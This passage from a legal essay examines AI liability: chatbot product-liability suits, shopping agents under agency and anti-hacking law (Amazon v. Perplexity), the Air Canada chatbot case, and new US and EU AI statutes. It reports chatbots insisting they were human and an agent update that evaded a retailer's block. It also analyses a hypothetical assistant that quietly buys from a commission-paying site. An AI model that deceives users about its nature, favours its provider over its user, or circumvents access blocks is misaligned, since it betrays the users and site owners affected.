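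Her main theory was product liability. A manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design or an inadequate warning even if it was not negligent. But many states judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, so in practice "strict liability" is closer to negligence than its name suggests.

Character Technologies replied that its app was a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida reviewed earlier cases in which courts refused to treat ideas as products, including lawsuits that blamed violence on video games and a suicide on Dungeons & Dragons. But in 2022 a Florida trial court let a man hit by a Lyft driver sue over the design of the Lyft app, which he said had distracted the driver.

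In the May 2025 order, Judge Anne Conway combined the two lines of cases. She held that Character.AI is a product where Garcia's claims concern defects in the app, but not where they concern "ideas or expressions within the app". She treated the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and the use of human mannerisms as alleged design defects. The chatbots wrote "Uhm", showed a typing indicator, and often insisted that they were real people. Conway recognized that the conversations may have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

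This is persuasive for age checks, which an engineer could add without changing what the chatbot writes. It is harder to apply to the mannerisms, since a chatbot that insists it is human does so in words. A jury would have to decide how much of the harm came from the lack of safeguards and how much from what the characters said.

Conway also allowed negligence claims to proceed, because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In all these rulings, she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true.

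Conway also held that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer, because it had allegedly contributed technology to the underlying model and supplied specialized computing services that the app could not have run without. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman (2025) worries that any company whose model other businesses build on could now be strictly liable for what they do with it. The order is somewhat narrower, since Conway wrote that the use of similar technology that Google had made public would not have been enough. But she did not say how much involvement would be enough, and a developer that customizes its model for a business customer could be at risk.

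### Settlements and later lawsuits

The defendants asked for permission to appeal the free-speech question immediately, with support from civil liberties groups including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF and CDT's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025)). No appeals court decided the question. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The order is therefore still one trial judge's view at an early stage of the case, though lawyers cite it often.

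Other families have sued OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued in California in August 2025, alleging defective design and inadequate warnings. OpenAI has denied responsibility and argued that he misused ChatGPT, a standard defence in product cases. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's death, and Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes her case as part of "mounting litigation" of this kind.

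In a social media case based on a similar theory, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta asked the judge in June 2026 to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content rather than to the platforms. An AI company would have difficulty making that argument because its own software writes the messages. But a chatbot case is more likely to depend on particular words, so the free-speech defence may be stronger.

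Legislators could settle the classification directly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would apply product liability law to AI systems. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already treats software as a product.

### What each category requires

| Company treated as | What it can be liable for | What can defeat the claim |
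|---|---|---|
| Publisher | False, damaging statements of fact made negligently or, about public figures, with actual malice | Truth, a reader who would not take the statement as fact, reasonable care, no harm |
| Speaker | Only expression that the Constitution leaves unprotected or less protected, such as incitement and defamation | The First Amendment |
| Product maker | Injury from a defective design or inadequate warning | Harm that came from ideas rather than design, misuse, another cause |

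Product liability would probably not help Wolf River or Starbuck, because it generally covers injury to people and property, not damage to a reputation or lost business. So even if courts fully accept the product theory, anyone whom a chatbot falsely accuses would still face the difficulty over fault in defamation law. Defamation law, for its part, does not fit a family like Garcia's, because it covers damage to reputation.

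Under these categories, an AI company's legal defences can also weaken one another. A company that claims a chatbot's words as its own speech has the strongest constitutional defence, but will find it harder to deny being the publisher of a defamatory answer or to claim immunity under Section 230. Character Technologies instead relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Goldman notes that this let the company avoid saying who had written them, but thinks it gave up some of its best arguments by doing so.

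### The free-speech objection

Character Technologies argued that courts have consistently used the First Amendment to dismiss negligence and product claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech blamed for a minor's suicide. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* finds a "mountain" of precedent for this. On this argument, if a publisher is not liable when a disturbed reader imitates a novel, calling an app a product should not change the result. If juries can award millions over a conversation, companies also have a reason to make their chatbots bland for everyone.

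Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold", "at this stage", that the chatbot's output is speech, because the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice if a company hands a decision to an AI system.

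Goldman replies that speech means stringing words together, and that the real uncertainty is who the speaker is. He also considers the line between an app's defects and its ideas illusory, because discussing the defects requires discussing what the app does. FIRE, a free-speech organization that supported the early appeal, calls Conway's analysis "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

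The critics are probably right that a chatbot's output is speech, at least in that a state could not ban chatbots from criticizing the governor. People have a strong interest in reading such answers even if no human chose the words. Conway's doubts about expressive choice apply better to a program that removes posts than to one that writes paragraphs. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that, in an August 2026 ruling in California, a federal judge did not regard algorithms that predict what users will find interesting as protected speech. That ruling is also of limited help to plaintiffs, because those algorithms select posts and do not write them.

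However, protection for speech does not rule out liability. Defamation law regularly punishes speech, subject to the fault rules in *Sullivan*. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a young woman's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself, mostly by text and phone, and rejected her free-speech defence. Unlike a novelist, who writes for the general public, she was answering one vulnerable person whose state of mind she knew. A chatbot that continues a conversation after a user mentions suicide is closer to her than to a novelist, although the company behind it may know nothing about that user.

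Claims about design features avoid more of the objection, because a rule that an app must check ages, or alert someone when a child describes a plan for suicide, does not depend on whether the chatbot's opinions are acceptable. In May 2025 Goldman argued that an app cannot be defective for failing to check ages because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring such checks online. The following month, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. That decision concerned sexual material that the state may keep from children, so it doesn't settle whether a state can require age checks for chatbots in general. The ruling would have helped Garcia most with her complaint that the app let a 14-year-old have sexual conversations.

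## Shopping agents and the law of acting for someone else

A shopping agent works for the shopper, whereas Workday and Eightfold sell their software to employers, and the people it assesses have no say in its use. The user gives the shopping agent a task and often a way to pay, and it searches for products, compares them and buys. A person who did this for a client would be a legal agent, with the power to commit the client to a purchase and a duty of loyalty to the client. US law lets AI agents commit their users to purchases in much the same way, but it doesn't automatically make anyone owe those users a duty of loyalty.

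### Electronic agents

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The Act's standard definition of an "electronic agent", which appears in the Maine Legislature's bill, covers software and other automated tools that start a transaction or answer electronic messages without a person checking each step. An AI agent that fills a basket and pays for it fits the definition, as does a warehouse system that reorders stock.

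Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. An individual can also make a contract with someone else's electronic agent. A buyer therefore can't escape a purchase just because no human approved it. Another section of the model law behind the statute makes people responsible for electronic records that result from their own acts. According to the official commentary, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, because a tool has no will of its own and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results.

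Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, only a person, which includes a company, can be a legal agent. The commentary calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so an electronic agent is legally a tool, despite its name. The commentary adds that an unexpected malfunction does not change this.

The 1999 law's drafters thought programs might one day act autonomously, and suggested that courts could adapt the definition if they did. They seem to have thought less about who would write the programs. According to their commentary, the intention needed for a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine. A company with an automated ordering system is usually responsible for both. With a consumer's shopping agent, the provider does the programming and the consumer only uses the result, but the consumer has to pay the seller.

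This is still a reasonable rule for sellers, who can't see how a customer's software works and need to be able to rely on the orders they receive. Courts can also cancel some contracts made by mistake, particularly if the other side knew about the mistake. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) shows how hard the law on mistakes is to apply to software. Two trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the trades. It looked at what the programmer knew when writing the code, since the programs had only followed that code. This approach would not work well for a language model, because nobody writes its individual decisions in advance.

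### A ticket for $390

Suppose a traveller tells an AI assistant to buy a flight to Chicago for under $400. The assistant buys a non-refundable ticket for $390 from a travel site that pays the assistant's provider a $20 commission. Another site, which pays no commission, was selling the same ticket for $350. The provider doesn't mention any of this, and a week later the traveller has to cancel the trip.

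The traveller is almost certainly bound by the purchase, because the price was within the limit and the instruction didn't mention refunds. The model electronic transactions law lets individuals undo certain mistakes they make in dealing with another party's electronic agent, but here the traveller's own software made the choice. For bookings made at least a week before departure, a federal rule requires airlines to let customers either cancel within 24 hours or hold a fare for that long. The rule doesn't bind independent travel sites, and the traveller would have missed the deadline anyway.

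A human buying agent would owe the client reasonable care and would have to follow instructions as the client reasonably meant them. Buying a non-refundable ticket would break these duties if the client had mentioned that the trip might be cancelled. Otherwise it might not, since cheap tickets are often non-refundable. Taking the commission is a much clearer breach. Unless the client had agreed to it after hearing the relevant facts, the agent would have to give the client the $20 even if the client had lost nothing. The agent might also lose any fee and owe the extra $40 the client paid for the ticket. If the travel site knew that the agent was hiding the commission, the client might be able to cancel the purchase.

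Comparing an AI provider to an ordinary travel agent holds it to a lower standard. Airlines and hotels have long paid travel agents commission, many customers know this, and US courts disagree on whether a travel agent acts for the traveller or the supplier. The AI provider looks worst when compared to a personal assistant or a professional buyer, whom the client pays to act in the client's interests.

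The assistant can't owe any of these duties. The provider could owe them if it were the traveller's legal agent, as Workday allegedly is for employers. The traveller would argue that the provider agreed to buy a flight on their behalf and took their instructions. The provider would reply that it only supplied software, which the traveller operated, and its terms would probably support that. How the contract labels the relationship isn't decisive, but the traveller would be asking the court for a novel ruling.

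Otherwise, the traveller has to rely on contract and consumer law.

| What the traveller wants back | From a human buying agent | From the AI provider, if it is not a legal agent |
|---|---|---|
| The $20 commission | Recoverable, even without a loss | Usually the provider's to keep, unless its contract or another law forbids the payment |
| The $40 overpayment | Recoverable if disloyalty or carelessness caused it | Recoverable if the provider broke a promise, such as to find the lowest price, or deceived the traveller |
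| The $390 fare | Recoverable if the agent ignored an instruction or was careless | Difficult, because terms often cap damages and negligence law often excludes purely financial losses |

The provider might fall into an older category, the "ticket agent" of federal aviation law. The term includes an intermediary in the sale of flights that presents itself as a source of flight information or reservations and receives compensation related to the sale. The commission would help the provider meet this definition, but a company that offers a general assistant could deny that it presents itself as such a source. The Department of Transportation can penalize ticket agents for unfair or deceptive practices, but travellers generally can't sue under that law.

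Hardly anyone would sue over $20 or $40, even with a strong claim, and many consumer contracts also rule out class actions. But a provider that earned $20 on each of a million bookings would collect $20 million. EU consumer law partly addresses this by banning undisclosed payments for a higher ranking in search results. It is less clear whether the ban covers an assistant that buys something without showing any results.

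### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The main US lawsuit over shopping agents is about whether a shop has to let them use its site. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize this, and that Perplexity declined to identify the assistant's traffic to Amazon. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon then blocked Comet, Perplexity released an update that evaded the block, and Amazon sent a formal demand to stop.

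Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Amazon called Perplexity an intruder and argued that it didn't matter that the "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, 2025).

To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon argued that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as its customers'. It relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which concerned a company that let people manage their social media accounts in one place. Users had given the company access to their Facebook accounts, but the Ninth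 Circuit held it liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared Facebook to a bank, which can turn away a visitor even if a customer has lent the visitor the key to a safe deposit box.

According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Perplexity argued in its defence that none of its computers had contacted Amazon's, and that any intent to enter an account was the user's because its assistant acted at the user's direction. In its appeal brief, which PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* describes, Perplexity pointed out that the assistant can't log in to a user's account by itself and needs the user's authorization to make a purchase.

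Perplexity compared its AI shopping assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon noted that Perplexity had itself compared the assistant to an efficient human shopper (Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

Judge Maxine Chesney accepted Amazon's view on March 9, 2026. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on *Power Ventures* in granting a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the assistant out of Amazon accounts during the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold before it took effect. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered. He added that much of the case depended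 on finding the right analogy, according to a news report on Stockopedia.

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside, holding that Amazon was unlikely to win on either hacking claim. The court first looked at how Comet works. The user's browser requests each page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The court reasoned that Perplexity had not itself entered Amazon's computers, because its servers never contact Amazon directly.

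The court also held that Perplexity had not used the assistant to access Amazon, because the user does so with the assistant's help. The Act applies only to a person who gains access, and "however advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". The judges also noted that the Act is a criminal law, so courts resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading, shoppers might themselves have committed a crime by helping Perplexity gain access. McCarthy (2026), who had called Chesney's ruling "shockingly poor", welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

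The ruling fits the law on electronic agents, because both treat the user as the one acting and the software as the means. It is less convincing about who decides what happens, since Perplexity's servers determine many of the steps. A human assistant who kept logging in to a client's account after Amazon had told them to stop would plainly be accessing it, and could be liable under *Power Ventures*. Amazon lost its hacking claim here because software did the same job. This leaves retailers with an accountability gap, though not everyone would want to close it. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the court that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

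The outcome also depends on where the agent's browser runs, which shoppers would hardly notice. If it ran on the provider's own servers, those servers would contact Amazon directly and the provider might be liable. The law firm Wilson Sonsini therefore advises AI companies to avoid direct connections with the websites their agents use.

The judges ruled only on the meaning of "access" on these facts. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort, the law of civil wrongs. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy seats quickly, and wonders whether Amazon could still win under other laws.

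Amazon asked the court to rehear the case. According to MLex (2026), it argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue AI agents and should be able to set the terms on which agents enter. The court refused on September 10.

### Amazon turns to its terms of service

The August ruling left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service, and on September 21 the company filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of giving the Ninth Circuit a false account of what Perplexity's servers do. If Amazon can prove that those servers contact its store, the August ruling will lose its main factual basis. But Amazon's own expert had conceded in the trial court that Perplexity's servers made no direct requests to Amazon.com.

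Contract law has a drawback for Amazon. Perplexity's brief says Amazon has acknowledged that its Conditions of Use bind its customers and not Perplexity. Amazon might instead argue that Perplexity wrongly induced customers to break those terms, but its own customers would still be in breach. Goldman worries that if websites rely more on such terms, people could face serious legal trouble for visiting a site without first checking whether they are allowed to.

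A website can also block an agent. The day before it filed the complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorized AI agent violated conditions the shoppers had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use the details without seeing them. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

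The comparison between shopping agents and delivery apps is imperfect, because a delivery app runs its own marketplace, while a shopping agent may be more like a friend sent to buy something. Even so, a restaurant can usually refuse to serve that friend.

None of these rulings decides what Perplexity owes its users. *Bullying Is Not Innovation* (2025), the company's post about the lawsuit, argued that an AI assistant works for its user. If the assistant steered a customer to a bad deal, the customer could quote the post as evidence that Perplexity had agreed to act on the customer's behalf. Perplexity could answer with the Ninth Circuit's description of the assistant as a tool the customer was using.

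### When the chatbot belongs to the business

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said that customers could claim its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid full price, flew, and applied for the difference. Air Canada refused because its policy, explained on a page of the website that the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

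In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, said this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and the customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

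The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada had offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked. But the result seems right, because an airline would also have been liable if an employee had given the same answer. It also follows the principle that binds the traveller to the $390 ticket, that anyone who uses software to deal with others is responsible to them for what it does.

That principle is harder on consumers than on businesses. Air Canada could test its chatbot, correct it, or negotiate with its supplier. If Moffatt had used a personal AI assistant that misread a correct page, Air Canada would have owed nothing, and Moffatt could have sought compensation only from the assistant's provider, under terms the provider had written.

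### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want companies to owe loyalty to the people who depend on their technology, even if the common law would not treat the companies as agents. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin proposed that online companies owe duties to users whose data they hold, similar to those that doctors owe patients and lawyers owe clients. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed barring companies from using data or designing technology against the best interests of people who trust them. The Data Care Act, first introduced in the Senate in 2018, would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, but Congress did not pass it.

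These proposals began with personal data, but the argument is stronger for a company whose software spends its users' money. *AI Agents and the Law*, which deals partly with shopping agents, adds that computer scientists have worked hard on getting software to do what its user wants, but much less on loyalty. The assistant that bought the $390 ticket followed its instruction without being loyal, because its choice favoured its provider.

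Loyalty might seem to require a state of mind, which software may not have. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest avoiding this problem by holding the people and companies that use AI to objective standards of behaviour. For a shopping agent, a court could ask whether a reasonable buyer with the same instructions and no commission might have made the same purchase.

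Lina Khan and David Pozen raise the best-known objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argue that directors of US companies already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and that a business that earns its money from advertising can't easily put its users first as well. They also fear that a vague duty of loyalty would change little and would distract from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies. The conflict with shareholders doesn't rule out a duty of loyalty, because investment advisers also have shareholders and the law still requires them to put clients first. But the conflict does suggest that a specific rule, such as a ban on secret commissions, would work better than a general instruction to be loyal.

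Another objection to banning commissions is that they can pay for an assistant that people use for free, so a ban could leave it only to those who can afford a subscription. Disclosure would be a milder remedy, but most people would click "accept" without reading. A notice at purchase, showing the $20 commission next to the cheaper ticket, would be more useful than a paragraph in the terms of service. However, it would make the assistant slower, and users might learn to ignore it.

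A duty would also be difficult to enforce one purchase at a time. The traveller sees a single ticket and cannot tell that the assistant favours sites that pay it commission. Regulators or researchers could look for a pattern by giving the assistant thousands of similar requests and comparing its choices with the commissions offered. That would be easier if providers had to keep records of the options their agents considered.

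Retailers object for a different reason: a company that had to put its users first might feel entitled to disguise its agent or get round a shop's blocks. Amazon accuses Perplexity of doing much the same. A duty of loyalty wouldn't justify such conduct if it were unlawful, because even a human agent has no duty to break the law for a client. But a retailer that can keep agents out can also charge for letting them in, or admit only those that agree to show its advertisements. Perplexity says Amazon's real aim is to protect its advertising business. If that is right, the provider of a loyal agent might have to choose between accepting such terms and telling its users that the agent can't shop at Amazon.

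## Laws that assign duties to AI roles directly

Legislatures have passed laws for some uses of AI that name providers and deployers and set out the duties of each, though a duty of loyalty for shopping agents is still only a proposal by scholars. Someone who relies on such a law may not need to show that a software company is an employment agency or a credit bureau. Most of these laws are new, and several have not taken effect yet.

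| Law | Applies from | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California employment regulations | October 1, 2025 | The state's Civil Rights Department and people alleging discrimination |
| California Assembly Bill 316 | January 1, 2026 | Anyone who sues under California law over harm involving AI |
| EU Product Liability Directive (revised) | Products that reach the market after December 9, 2026 | Injured people |
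| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | January 1, 2027 | The state attorney general |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | January 1, 2027 | The state's privacy agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit; August 2, 2028 for medical devices | National regulators |

### California's definition of an agent

California's employment regulations define an agent as anyone acting on an employer's behalf, directly or indirectly, "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer", such as screening applicants. The definition still applies when an automated decision system does some or all of the work. Reed Smith's *California Civil Rights Council makes final revisions to regulations* reports that the council widened the definition before its final vote in March 2025.

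An automated decision system is a computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. Software that only ranks applicants therefore qualifies, even if recruiters often override it.

The regulations largely put the theory behind *Mobley v. Workday* into state law. They also make it easier to apply, because their definition of an agent does not mention a right to control the agent's work. An employer's inability to inspect the software should therefore matter less. But the vendor must still act on the employer's behalf. A vendor that runs the screening itself probably does, while one that sells a program for the employer to install and run could argue that it only supplied a tool.

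The regulations also require employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). That is a year longer than the time applicants generally have to file a complaint with the department, which they must do before suing. A court can consider whether a company tested its system for bias, how good the tests were and what the company did about the results. A company that refuses to disclose its test results may struggle to rely on them in its defence.

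### Blaming the software

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, a company sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI it developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Air Canada came close to making this argument about its chatbot.

The law firm Baker Botts fairly calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban removes a defence without creating a new claim, so the plaintiff must still prove that the defendant is liable under some other rule. The defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or argue that someone else was at fault, so a provider and a deployer can still blame each other.

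The hardest cases will probably concern foreseeability. A company that argues nobody could have predicted its model's behaviour comes close to the banned defence, but the statute expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. The statute also can't establish intent for claims that require it, such as intentional discrimination. Because it is a state law, it should not affect federal claims such as those under Title VII.

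### Colorado's first Act and its replacement

Colorado's more ambitious AI Act of 2024 would have required the developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a decision about something like a job, a loan or a home. To be a substantial factor, an AI output had to assist the decision and be able to change its outcome.

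The Act never took effect. The legislature postponed it until June 30, 2026, and on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new law mainly requires companies to provide information. It drops the duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and to assess a system's impact (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending legal challenge by xAI could delay the new law too.

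### A rejected applicant in Denver

Suppose an employer in Denver uses a vendor's software to rank applicants, and a low rank contributes to one person's rejection. Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the vendor is a developer and the employer is a deployer. The vendor must tell the employer the software's purpose, its known limitations and, as far as the vendor knows, the categories of its training data. The employer must give notice that it uses the software, though a prominent public posting is enough.

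Within 30 days of the rejection, the employer must explain in plain language what part the software played. It must also tell the applicant how to find out the software's name and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The applicant can have factual errors corrected and ask a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". That person must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the software's output.

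These duties would help applicants who do not know whether software assessed them or who made the software, but they would be less useful to applicants who disagree with the result. The right to correct errors does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant could correct a wrong job title but not a low rank.

If the applicant sues for discrimination under state law, the court must divide fault between the employer and the vendor. If it found the vendor 60% at fault, the vendor's share of a $50,000 award would be $30,000. The statute voids contract clauses that make one company cover damages for the other's part in the discrimination. But the vendor is liable under this section only if the employer used the software in a way the vendor intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to.

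It is less clear whether every vendor can now be a defendant. The statute provides that a developer "may be held liable" under state discrimination laws, but it creates no new right to sue. A vendor could therefore argue that the applicant must still show that the vendor meets an existing definition in those laws, such as employer or employment agency. The applicant could reply that naming developers in the statute would then achieve very little. The applicant's reading seems better, but if a court preferred the vendor's, the case would still depend on the older categories.

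Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to notify and explain. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually first give a company 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. Only half of that year falls after the law takes effect, but the sum still suggests there will be few investigations. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC criticizes the law for lacking a private right to sue and for exempting many industries that are likely to use automated decisions.

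Some of these exemptions reintroduce the older categories. For example, the notice and explanation duties do not apply to medical devices that the FDA oversees, so whether software meets the FDA's criteria can affect which state duties apply to it. Hospitals and health insurers are also largely exempt, except when they hire people.

The statute also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets, configures or intends them for use in these decisions and their terms of use prohibit it. A disclaimer has a similar effect in medical device law. The exclusion might not protect an employer that ignores the terms and has a chatbot rank applicants, because it depends on whether "a person" intended that use, not only on whether the developer did.

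Colorado passed a separate law for chatbots in 2026. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that operators must, from January 1, 2027, estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence, and have a protocol for responding to suicide and self-harm. They also may not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. A family like Megan Garcia's could cite these duties without showing that a chatbot is a product, but would still need a legal basis to claim compensation.

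### When an output "materially influences" a decision

Senate Bill 26-189 covers software only if its output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The 2024 test was broader, requiring only that the output could have altered the outcome. The new law also excludes spreadsheets that do not use machine learning and need a person to analyze them. Judge Lin gave the same example of a tool whose supplier is not an agent.

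An applicant can rarely prove that a score changed a recruiter's mind, so the attorney general's draft rules presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is consistent with the outcome. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence made at the time, such as a record showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information.

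Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. It applies even if a recruiter studies an application carefully and happens to agree with the software, so the more accurate the software is, the more often its user must produce evidence. Crenshaw also thinks the presumption weakens the incentive to have people review decisions.

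Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence. But the employer controls the records that would show how the recruiter decided, so it is reasonable to ask for them. The greater risk is that recruiters will learn to write a sentence on every file claiming independent reasoning, whether or not they did any. Regulators could test for that by comparing how long recruiters spend on each application with how often they depart from the software's ranking.

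The draft would also require a deployer to include the final score or rank when people request their data, though the FCRA sometimes lets a credit bureau withhold it. Crenshaw argues that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters, and that companies should have to disclose only the categories of data behind a score. This argument is more persuasive for fraud detection than for hiring, where an applicant has little use for a score except to question it. The attorney general must adopt the rules by January 1, 2027.

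California's new privacy rules, which start on the same day, set a higher threshold. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover only systems that "substantially replace" human decision-making. A system falls outside them if a person understands its output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The software that ranked the Denver applicant could be covered in Colorado but not in California, even if recruiters in both states used it the same way.

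Once California's rules apply, however, they offer people more, because a business must usually let them opt out of the automated system or appeal its decision to a person who can overturn it. This requirement does not cover software that only assesses whether an applicant can do the job, provided it works and does not unlawfully discriminate.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work. The most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems.

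The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or assesses whether a person is creditworthy. Medical software usually qualifies as high-risk under a separate rule, which covers medical devices, and their safety components, that an independent body must assess under EU device law. A general chatbot would normally fall outside both this rule and device law if its maker does not intend it for medical purposes.

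The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), now in force, amends the AI Act and gives companies more time to comply with its high-risk duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027, respectively, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*.

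A provider of hiring software will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to supervise the software, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants it is using the software. The provider owes its duties even though applicants have no contract with it and employers make the final decision, so it cannot avoid them by arguing that it only supplies a tool.

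How much the software influences decisions also matters less for the EU's list than under Colorado's law. A listed system can fall outside the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. But this exception does not cover systems that profile people, as most software that scores applicants or borrowers does. In *SCHUFA*, by contrast, the result depended on how heavily lenders relied on the score.

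National regulators can fine companies that violate these duties up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms. Individuals can file a complaint and ask a deployer to explain the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The Act does not give anyone a right to compensation.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

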